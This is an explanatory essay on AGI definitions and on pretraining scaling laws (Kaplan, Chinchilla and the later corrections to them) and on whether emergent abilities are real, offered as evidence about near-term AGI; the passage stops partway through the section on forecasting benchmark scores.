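# Scaling laws, multimodal pretraining and agent scaffolds as evidence for near-term AGI

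## How the debate about general intelligence became a set of measurable questions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, from drafting a contract to learning an unfamiliar game. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1950s about whether such a machine is possible. Since about 2020, much of the field has worked on questions that engineers can settle by experiment: how far a model's errors fall when it gets more computation, whether one network can learn text, images and sound together, and how long a job a model can finish when it has tools. The answers are now the main evidence people offer for expecting AGI soon, though none of these questions is the original one of whether AGI is possible.

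### The older disputes

The British mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to argue about, so in 1950 he proposed replacing it with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reviews objections to this test. Passing may not be enough to show intelligence, since the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. An intelligent machine could also fail, because the test measures how human it seems, and it has to fake typing errors and pretend to be slow at arithmetic. Judges are unreliable too, and one failed a human because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

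In 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, working with Cliff Shaw, finished Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. By 1976 Newell and Simon argued that general intelligence requires only a physical symbol system, meaning a device that stores symbols, combines them into expressions and transforms the expressions by definite procedures. They also argued that nothing else could be generally intelligent. If they were right, building AGI meant finding the right symbols and procedures and writing them down.

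The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought nobody could write down the rules for intelligent behavior. In his view, a good driver does not consult rules. She sees what the situation calls for through long practice and her body's familiarity with the world, and any rule you extract from her needs further rules about when it applies. This was an argument against programs made of explicit rules, and it had much less bearing on other kinds of machines.

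In 1980, John Searle argued that running a program, whatever the program, is not enough for understanding. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. The person receives slips of paper with Chinese characters on them and follows the rules to produce replies, which readers outside take for those of a fluent speaker. Searle argued that the person still understands no Chinese, and that a computer following the same rules has nothing the person lacks. The usual reply is that the person is only one component and the whole room understands. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook, do everything in their head, and still not understand Chinese.

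### An equation for intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would apply equally to a human, a fly and a chess program. They collected definitions from psychologists and boiled them down to one idea: intelligence is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent, in this broad sense, is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. The formal version reads:

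Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in the set E

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its intelligence. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, with rewards capped so that the total never exceeds 1. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that meet this cap. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth.

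The weights build in Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Legg and Hutter's example is the series 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone continues with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits the series and gives 58 as the next number. An agent that expects simple patterns does well on average under this weighting. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it succeeds in one environment and fails in almost all the others.

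No one can compute the score exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest one with a given output requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general procedure can tell which of those will run forever. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true value, but nobody can confirm how close it has come. The choice of weights is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The choice of weights matters because a different set can reverse the ranking of two agents. Anyone who averages benchmarks into one number has the same problem.

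In hindsight, the most important passage in Legg and Hutter seems to be a short one about compressing text. Mahoney had suggested replacing Turing's test with a compression test. Compressing text well is mathematically equivalent to predicting it well. The best programs of the time compressed English to about 1.5 bits per character, while people, who can draw on grammar, world knowledge and the thread of an argument, managed about 1. A machine fails Turing's test when it produces a sentence that a human would be unlikely to write, so a machine that predicted human dialogue extremely well could pass. Legg and Hutter said it was not clear that a powerful compressor would easily become a general-purpose intelligence, and this remains the central worry about this line of work.

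### What does more computation buy?

Engineers now train language models to reduce a quantity almost identical to Mahoney's. A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are pieces of words, and produces a probability for every possible next token. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more likely, and repeats this over a very large amount of text. Engineers call this first stage pretraining. The loss is the average next-token prediction error on text the network has not seen, and lower is better. If the network gave the correct token a probability of one half, the error for that token is one bit; if it gave one eighth, the error is three bits.

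After pretraining, a model can be trained further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kind more likely. Engineers now use "agent" in a narrower sense to mean a model together with a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let the model act over many steps.

The best-known argument that so crude a recipe could work is historical. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviews seventy years of AI research and finds the same pattern in four fields. Chess researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same course twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that drew on knowledge of words and the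 vocal tract, and in vision, learned networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Each time, built-in knowledge helped at first but later held back progress, because computation kept getting cheaper and only general methods could take advantage of it. Sutton names two methods that seem to scale without limit, search and learning.

That is good evidence about which methods work best, but weaker evidence about how much they can achieve. In all four cases, researchers could agree on what a correct move or a correct transcript was, and much human work has no such agreed standard.

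*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the independent writer Gwern Branwen wrote after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, set out the hypothesis that intelligence is simple units and simple learning procedures applied to varied experience at a sufficient scale. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token of internet text, but it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and its loss continued the downward trend seen in smaller models.

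Branwen also offers a conjecture about why size should matter. A small network with little data memorises sums, because storing a few thousand of them takes less capacity than learning to add. Given enough sums, storing the answers takes more capacity than learning to add, and doing the arithmetic becomes the most compact way to predict the text. Branwen acknowledges that nobody could have predicted GPT-3's most striking abilities from its scores on several standard language benchmarks. Branwen also had no way to say which ability would come next, or at what loss.

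Still, people could now test their disagreements about scaling. GPT-3 cost around $5 million to train. Someone who doubted the scaling hypothesis could name a loss that a model a hundred times larger would not reach, or a task it would fail, and someone with enough money could train that model and check.

### What each substitution left out

Turing's pass-or-fail test gave way to a score for how well a model predicts unseen text, which can improve by degrees. This helps engineers because a test that every machine fails gives them no guidance. But the score leaves out the human judge, who could notice an evasive answer and press on it. Measuring whether an agent finishes a job restores some contact with the world, though another program often does the grading.

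Newell and Simon asked what ingredients thought requires, and their programs also served as theories of human problem-solving whose steps a reader could follow. Researchers later turned to asking which method improves fastest as computation grows. The networks they train consist of a great many numbers that nobody chose, and do not explain thought as those earlier programs did. Sutton does not consider this a loss, because he thinks the contents of minds are hopelessly complex and researchers should stop looking for simple accounts of them.

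Engineers more or less conceded Dreyfus's point about rules and instead tested whether a machine can learn a skill from examples, as measured by its error on new ones. They left aside his arguments about bodies and situations. Part of those arguments remains in the symbol grounding problem, which is how words come to refer to things.

No measurable question replaced Searle's question of whether a machine understands anything. Legg and Hutter say they care about understanding only so far as it changes measurable performance, and Searle stipulates that performance stays the same. They add that something can be irrelevant to their goal and still exist. A loss curve, however steep, is therefore not evidence for or against Searle's view, though this matters little to someone worried about what machines will be able to do.

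### Two working definitions of AGI

A definition of AGI based on performance still has to specify which tasks count and how well a system must do them. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) reviewed nine definitions and proposed a grid. One axis is generality, narrow or general. The other is performance relative to adults who have the relevant skill: "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile, "Expert" the 90th, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. The level below these, "Emerging", means equal to an unskilled person or slightly better, and is where they placed ChatGPT and its rivals in September 2023. They think "Competent AGI", which requires at least matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, best fits what most people have meant by AGI. Hardly anyone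 could meet that standard, since it would require one person to be as good as the median accountant, the median translator and the median programmer.

Their definition covers what a system can do, not how it does it or whether anyone deploys it. It requires the ability to learn new skills but no physical abilities. They offer no benchmark and don't specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports another complaint, from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who argue that a two-way split hides degrees of generality and propose five levels.

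Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a single well-educated adult as the standard. They base their test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. They score ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, and define AGI as a total of 100.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
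|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Twelve of the thirty points that GPT-5 gained came from handling images and sound, so part of the gain reflects new kinds of input rather than better reasoning. The total also depends on weighting the ten abilities equally, which Hendrycks and colleagues admit is one choice among many. They warn that a system could score 90 and still be crippled by scoring zero on memory storage. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. If that is right, the natural summary is the lowest of the ten scores, which did not improve from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

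Psychologists validated these tests on people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this leaves open whether an adapted item measures the same property in a machine. Legg and Hutter had raised a similar objection more bluntly in 2007, arguing that a computer might earn a respectable IQ score with special-purpose tricks and be almost useless at anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions because companies sometimes train on near-copies of them, which resembles Block's lookup table on a small, practical scale.

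The two definitions differ most on tools. Suppose an agent can't form lasting memories but finishes a month-long project by keeping good notes in a file. If only capabilities matter, as Morris and colleagues hold, there seems to be little reason to count the notes against it. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. Much of the disagreement about how close AGI is depends on whether abilities that rely on these workarounds should count as general, which no benchmark will settle.

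### The objection that AGI is no goal at all

Some researchers would drop the term "AGI". Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that it gives a false impression of agreement. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as machines that work largely on their own and outperform people at most economically valuable work, while press reports describe an agreement with Microsoft that defines it by $100 billion in profits. "Generality" alone has at least eight meanings in machine learning. They say that when the goal is this vague, almost any result can be counted as progress and no experiment can refute a claim. They also consider defining the goal partly political, because someone has to decide which abilities are worth having. They want many specific goals, chosen by more kinds of people.

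The obvious reply is to define the thing better, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues grant that Morris and colleagues have gone some way towards doing so. They doubt it is enough. People like AGI as a goal because it unites the field behind one vision, which is the very thing they object to, and the word now carries too much hype for a careful definition to tame. Google researchers have kept trying anyway: *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) extends the levels with a taxonomy of the human abilities a system would have to match. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects from another side, that human abilities are not really general and copying their breadth is too limited an ambition. Even Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thinks of AGI as "like a moment in time", according to Scientific American's *In the Race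 to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

The critics seem right about the goal, or at least that one word has too many meanings. Their argument is weaker against a forecast with a stated definition, because such a forecast can turn out wrong.

### The argument in four steps

The case for near-term AGI from scaling has four steps, and each can fail separately.

1. More training compute lowers loss, by an amount engineers can predict. This fails if the curve flattens or the supply of useful data runs out.
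2. Lower loss brings ability. This fails if models get better at predicting text without getting better at anything people want done. Reinforcement learning complicates the step, since it can raise ability without lowering the loss.
3. Ability plus tools completes long tasks. This fails if small errors pile up: an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never catches a mistake, finishes a hundred-step job only 37% of the time.
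4. The trend continues until a system matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. This fails if money, chips or electricity give out first, or if the tasks that improve are mainly the ones that are easy to score.

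## Scaling laws for pretraining

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters (N), the number of tokens it trains on (D), or its training compute (C), measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. C is therefore roughly 6 × N × D, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must train on fewer tokens.

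To find a scaling law, a team trains dozens or hundreds of small models, varying the size and the amount of text, and records each one's final loss. When loss is plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, the points usually lie close to a straight line. This relationship is called a power law, and it means that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same fraction. The team fits a curve to the points and extends it to predict the loss of a larger model before anyone trains it. The prediction is worth a lot of money because a company can usually afford only one attempt at its largest model.

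### The first laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models. The models had from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the datasets had from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, all from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss fell as a power of each quantity, as long as the other quantities weren't limiting it.

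| Quantity | Loss is proportional to | Effect of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | N^−0.076 | 16% lower |
| Tokens | D^−0.095 | 20% lower |
| Compute, spent in the best way | C^−0.050 | 11% lower |

These returns are poor, since with an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times the compute. But loss followed the same power law across eight orders of magnitude of compute, and hardly anything else mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, and loss on books and Wikipedia fell in step with loss on web pages. Later work has mostly agreed. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and finds that nearly every study that fits a pure power law gets a compute exponent of about 0.05.

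Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, so a team with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times as big and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this looks odd at first, since Kaplan's exponents show loss falling faster with data than with parameters. But a larger model gets more out of each token, so it needs fewer of them to reach a given loss. Companies followed Kaplan's advice, training GPT-3 and DeepMind's even larger Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens each.

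Kaplan and colleagues recognized that their scaling laws had to fail at some point. Under their recipe, the amount of text grows so slowly with compute (C) that it allows the loss to fall only as C^−0.03, but their law for compute has the loss falling faster, as C^−0.05. The two curves eventually cross, and beyond that point the laws contradict each other. The team estimated that the crossing would occur at about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and at a loss of about 1.7 nats (2.5 bits) per token. They conjectured that this loss might be roughly the inherent unpredictability of language.

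### Chinchilla

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) revisited how to split a compute budget between model size and training data in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split by three methods.

1. They took models of fixed sizes, trained each for four different lengths of time, and checked which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best size grew as C^0.50.
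2. They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each, so that small models saw a lot of text and large ones saw little. For each budget, a graph of loss against size forms a valley, and the bottom of the valley is the best size. It grew as C^0.49.
3. They fitted one formula to all the final losses. Here the best size grew as C^0.46.

The formula is the one that most people now mean by "Chinchilla scaling":

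L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss in nats per token. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because the next word is never completely certain. A/N^α is the added loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the added loss from training on a limited amount of text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

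Under the formula, the N that gives the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget C = 6 × N × D grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are about equal, that exponent is about one half, so parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. In practice this came to about 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 had fewer than two.

To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues used as much compute as Gopher had to train a model a quarter of the size on more than four times as much text. The model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, and scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects. Chinchilla also used a slightly better training algorithm, so the change in model size and data may not explain all of the improvement.

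By 2022 machines had probably become better than people at predicting text, but Chinchilla was plainly not a general intelligence. It needed 0.67 bits per byte on ordinary web text, where a byte is about one character of English. People managed about 1 bit per character in the comparison behind Mahoney's compression test. Some of the web text may have leaked into Chinchilla's training data, and the human figure comes from different text, but the gap is large.

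### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues on the learning rate, which sets how much the training algorithm adjusts the model at each step. Engineers raise it gradually at the start of training (warmup) and lower it towards the end (decay). Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length. This was a reasonable guess, but two groups tested it in 2024 and found that decay had very little to do with the disagreement.

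In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) rebuilt Kaplan's set-up, reproduced the original result, and then fixed one problem at a time, across more than 900 training runs.

| Set-up | Best model size grows as |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up, before any correction | C^0.84 |
| Also count the computation in the last layer | C^0.71 |
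| Also shorten the warmup for small models | C^0.60 |
| Also match the decay to the length of the run | C^0.57 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate for each size, without decay | C^0.50 |

(Kaplan's own raw figure was 0.88. The famous 0.73 came after a correction for batch size, the number of tokens the model processes between adjustments.)

The last layer turns the network's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out of the compute count understates the computation by about 10% in the larger models and about 90% in the smallest. The learning-rate warmup was also too long for the small models, which were still in it when they should have been finishing training, so they needed more text than they otherwise would have. Both mistakes distort the results for small models far more than for large ones, which changes the slope of the fitted line.

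In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) assumed that the Chinchilla formula was right and used it to simulate Kaplan's study, with the same small model sizes and the vocabulary tables left out of the parameter count. The simulation gave exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, so Kaplan's method would produce a result very close to his even if Chinchilla's law were true. For two years, companies designed some of the most expensive models in the world around a result that was largely due to how parameters were counted.

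The 20-to-1 rule has held up better. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the published sizes of the Chinchilla models differ by up to 15.2% from those given by a standard formula. They refitted the law with each version of the sizes, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. The rule only accounts for training compute, though. A company that expects a billion users wants a small model that takes less compute to run, and will train it on well over 20 tokens per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model 0.6 times the best size needs only about 20% more training compute to reach the same loss.

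### A worked example

Take Chinchilla itself, with N = 70 billion and D = 1.4 trillion. N^0.34 is about 4,870, so the penalty for limited size is 406.4 / 4,870 = 0.0835. D^0.28 is about 2,520, so the penalty for limited text is 410.7 / 2,520 = 0.1632. The predicted loss is

1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 = 1.937

Now multiply the compute by ten and split it evenly, so that parameters and tokens each grow by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The prediction becomes

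1.69 + 0.0564 + 0.1182 = 1.865

Spending ten times as much raises the average probability the model gives the correct token from 14.4% to 15.5% (using a geometric average). How much this matters depends on what other improvements come with it.

However, when Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked the third method in *Chinchilla Scaling*, they found that the formula with these constants fitted the data badly. DeepMind had not published the underlying data, so they reconstructed 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in DeepMind's graph. The original team confirmed one reason for the bad fit: the fitting program had averaged the errors where it should have added them, and so it stopped too early. The other reason was that the paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which is enough to inflate the text penalty by about 13%.

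The original confidence interval for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was also evidence of the problem, because an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The corrected fit has E = 1.817, A = 482.0, B = 2085.4, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. It implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods, where the original fit implied about 70. Here are both versions for the same models:

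| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Published formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 1.921 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 1.886 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | 1.690 | 1.817 |

The published formula predicts that a model trained with a hundred times Chinchilla's compute would reach a loss of 1.814. Under the corrected formula, no amount of compute would reach that loss, although the formula's minimum loss has a standard error of 0.03, so this is not quite a flat contradiction. The disagreement looks worse when measured in compute. Reaching a loss of 1.92 would take about one and a half times Chinchilla's compute under the published formula and ten times under the corrected one.

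### Many curves fit the same points

Scaling-law extrapolations seem to remain uncertain even when the fitting is careful. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of training runs from the literature and fitted the Chinchilla formula to each in the standard way, searching from about 3,000 different guesses and keeping the best result. They then looked for other versions of the formula that fitted the same runs at least as well, and extended all of them to 300 times the largest run. The most optimistic and most pessimistic versions differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute required to reach a given loss.

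Part of this ambiguity comes from poor searching, since the standard procedure produced fitting errors 2% to 180% above the lowest it could have reached. But the ambiguity remains even when the search is nearly perfect. In an artificial dataset, two curves that both came within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold in the compute they implied.

The published Chinchilla formula predicts a lower minimum loss than the corrected one, and a slower decline toward it, but the two nearly coincide over the range of the experiments. Only much larger training runs can distinguish them, and scaling laws are meant to predict the results of such runs in advance.

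Mlodozeniec and Frei propose an algorithm that reports the full range of predictions from all the good fits, which seems like the minimum forecasters should expect. *Skaling* (2026) instead changes the formula. It keeps Chinchilla's exponents but lets the effects of model size and the amount of training text interact, as in Kaplan's formula, rather than simply adding them. This mostly extrapolates better than Chinchilla's formula, though on one dataset the two did about equally well on the most distant predictions. Nobody yet knows the right formula, which adds uncertainty to any long projection.

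### The GPT-4 prediction

The best public test of extrapolation is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained a series of small models in the same way as GPT-4, each with at most 1/10,000 of its compute, and fitted the curve L = aC^b + c to their losses, where C is training compute and c is the irreducible loss. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss, without looking at any partial results. The prediction was very close to GPT-4's actual loss on the test text, which was internal OpenAI code that was not in the training data.

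An accurate extrapolation across four orders of magnitude would be a respectable result in most sciences, and sceptics of scaling should take this one seriously. But it is a single run, and the company chose to publish it and gave no figure for the error. We don't know how many similar predictions have failed in private.

OpenAI predicted loss well even though Mlodozeniec and Frei found such fits ambiguous. It had only three numbers to fit, and runs covering an enormous range of compute, which must have helped. The bigger reason is probably that OpenAI was predicting loss from compute, which is easier than the reverse. Near the floor the curve is almost flat, so even a mediocre fit gives roughly the right loss for a given compute. At ten times Chinchilla's compute, the losses predicted by the published and corrected formulas differ by only 3%. That small difference becomes a large factor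 when the formulas are used to estimate the compute required for a target loss. AGI forecasters usually face this harder problem, because they pick a level of performance and estimate when someone will be able to afford it.

### Why would loss follow a power law?

Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory for any of their laws when they published, and called the relationships with model size and compute "especially mysterious". They compared this to knowing the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, without knowing about molecules. They mentioned a rough idea that an exponent reflects how many independent features the data has, with loss falling more slowly when there is more to learn.

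Hoffmann and colleagues could derive the form of their formula from standard learning theory, which splits a predictor's error into an irreducible part, a part due to limited model size and a part due to limited data. Theoretical results for simpler networks and for training algorithms suggested exponents of about one half, but the measured exponents were 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data.

Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* gives a more recent and better explanation. In this account, a network has to keep track of far more features of a text than its width, which is the number of values it carries for each token. The features therefore share space and interfere with one another, which adds an amount of loss proportional to 1/width. Adding layers reduces loss mainly by averaging out errors, and the loss that remains from these errors is proportional to 1/depth. Loss also falls with training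 time, as time to the power of minus one third.

A transformer's parameter count N grows as depth times width squared. If depth and width grow in proportion, N grows as the cube of the width, so 1/width is proportional to N^(−1/3). This predicts α = 0.33, and the two Chinchilla fits gave 0.34 and 0.35.

If this is right, it explains why the lines are straight and roughly how steep they are. It doesn't give the floor, the constants A and B, or the point where the lines would start to bend. That point matters most to a forecaster, and there are already hints of bending. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curve in their own results at high compute and left it for future work. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay on the tacit knowledge of people who train models, says that much of this knowledge is practical and lacks a good theory.

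### The floor, and running out of text

Nobody can measure E directly, because that would take a perfect predictor. Researchers instead estimate it by fitting it together with the scaling law's other parameters, and the estimate changes easily. When Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately added a constant to the sizes of the Chinchilla models, or subtracted one, the fitted E ranged from 1.57 to 1.90. E also depends on the text and the tokenizer, so a value from one study does not carry over to another.

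Kaplan and colleagues argued that a small further reduction in loss might mean a large improvement in what a model can do. This matters because Chinchilla's loss of about 1.95 is already close to any of these floors. Most of that loss is noise that no predictor could remove, so progress should be measured by the distance above the floor. In an essay that builds to a conclusion, for example, most of the words are easy to guess, and the few that depend on following the argument hardly affect the average loss.

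Text is the more immediate problem. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a trillion-parameter model should train on 21 trillion tokens, and a ten-trillion-parameter model on 216 trillion. A team that runs out of new text can train on the same text again, but Chinchilla's formula treats every token as new, because it was fitted to models that mostly trained on their data only once. The formula therefore counts the hundredth pass through a text as much as the first, which can't be right.

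According to the lecture notes *Scaling Laws*, Muennighoff and colleagues found that the benefit of repeating data shrinks predictably, and that past some point extra compute is better used on a larger model. But in experiments with a fixed 200 million tokens of web text, too many repetitions or too many parameters eventually made the loss rise again, because the model was memorising its training text. Stronger regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage memorising, made the loss improve steadily with model size again. Researchers have also proposed formulas that count distinct tokens separately from tokens seen and add a term for memorising. So a shortage of text doesn't stop the loss from falling, but the loss follows a different curve, with smaller gains than the one in the table above, and there is far less evidence about where that curve leads.

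### Compute is not time

The horizontal axis of a scaling law is compute, but people often read it as time. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) describes the resulting puzzle. Many people credit the scaling laws for AI's remarkably fast improvement, yet the laws show terrible returns to compute. AI improved quickly anyway because companies increased their spending even faster than the returns fell.

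With the corrected Chinchilla exponents, halving the gap between a model's loss and the loss floor takes about 49 times the compute. That would take just under three years if training compute grows fourfold every year, or about five and a half if it doubles every year. The scaling law doesn't predict this growth rate, which depends on factors such as chip factories, power stations and investors. The law also assumes a fixed method, but engineers keep improving their data and training algorithms, so any trend over calendar years reflects both scaling and these improvements.

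Scaling laws predict that returns will keep diminishing, as they have since Kaplan's 768-parameter model, so the regular reports of diminishing returns don't show that scaling has stopped working. Evidence of that would be a large model whose loss was clearly above the predicted curve. It would have to be well above, because fits differ on whether the loss floor is 1.69 or 1.82.

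## From prediction loss to abilities

A scaling law predicts how well a model will guess the next token. The second step in the case for near-term AGI is the claim that as loss falls, models gain abilities people will pay for, such as drafting a contract or fixing a bug. This has clearly been true in a broad sense, since GPT-4 had a lower loss than GPT-3 and could do far more. But a forecaster needs to know roughly what a model with a given loss will be able to do.

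### Sudden jumps

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of emergent abilities, which they defined as abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and so couldn't have been predicted by extending the smaller models' scores. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on sums with two- and three-digit numbers until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance at any size, but Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and about five times as much compute, beat chance.

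If abilities generally arrive like this, a forecast of loss says very little about them. A dangerous ability could also turn up without warning.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came mostly from the scoring, because an all-or-nothing test can hide a model's steady improvement. Suppose an answer has ten symbols, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect answer is p^10.

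| Chance of getting each symbol right | Average symbols right, out of 10 | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

A lower loss means the model is more likely to get each token right. If a task counts as solved only when every token is right, a smooth fall in loss can produce a score that stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

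Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many symbols had to be changed to correct each answer, and most of the jump disappeared. They also used more questions, because a test with a few hundred can't distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from zero. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. They also deliberately produced apparent emergence in small image networks, for instance by counting a reconstructed picture as a success only if its error fell below a fixed cut-off.

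This is convincing evidence that a model's score can jump without anything strange happening inside the model. But all-or-nothing scoring is often the right way to judge a piece of work. A bank transfer with nine of ten digits right, for example, is not 90% useful. Many abilities therefore do arrive suddenly for users, although someone who measures partial credit has a chance of predicting them.

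The choice of scoring method may not explain every sudden jump in ability. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of text. On exam questions and school maths problems, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Scores that gave partial credit showed the same threshold.

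Du and colleagues also found that models with the same loss scored about the same, whether they had reached that loss by being larger or by training on more text. So loss seems to be a good summary of ability among models trained in the same way on the same data.

### Can anyone predict a benchmark score?

Besides predicting GPT-4's loss, OpenAI predicted the model's success rate on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, which are the ones a forecaster most wants to know about. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and published a very accurate prediction for one group. It reported that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

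OpenAI also described a failure of extrapolation. In a task called hindsight neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of whether it paid off. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

In 2024, Meta used two steps to forecast its largest Llama 3 model's score on a science exam. It first predicted from compute how much probability the model would give to the correct answers, then used an S-shaped curve to convert that into a percentage score. The forecast extrapolated across four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly too low.

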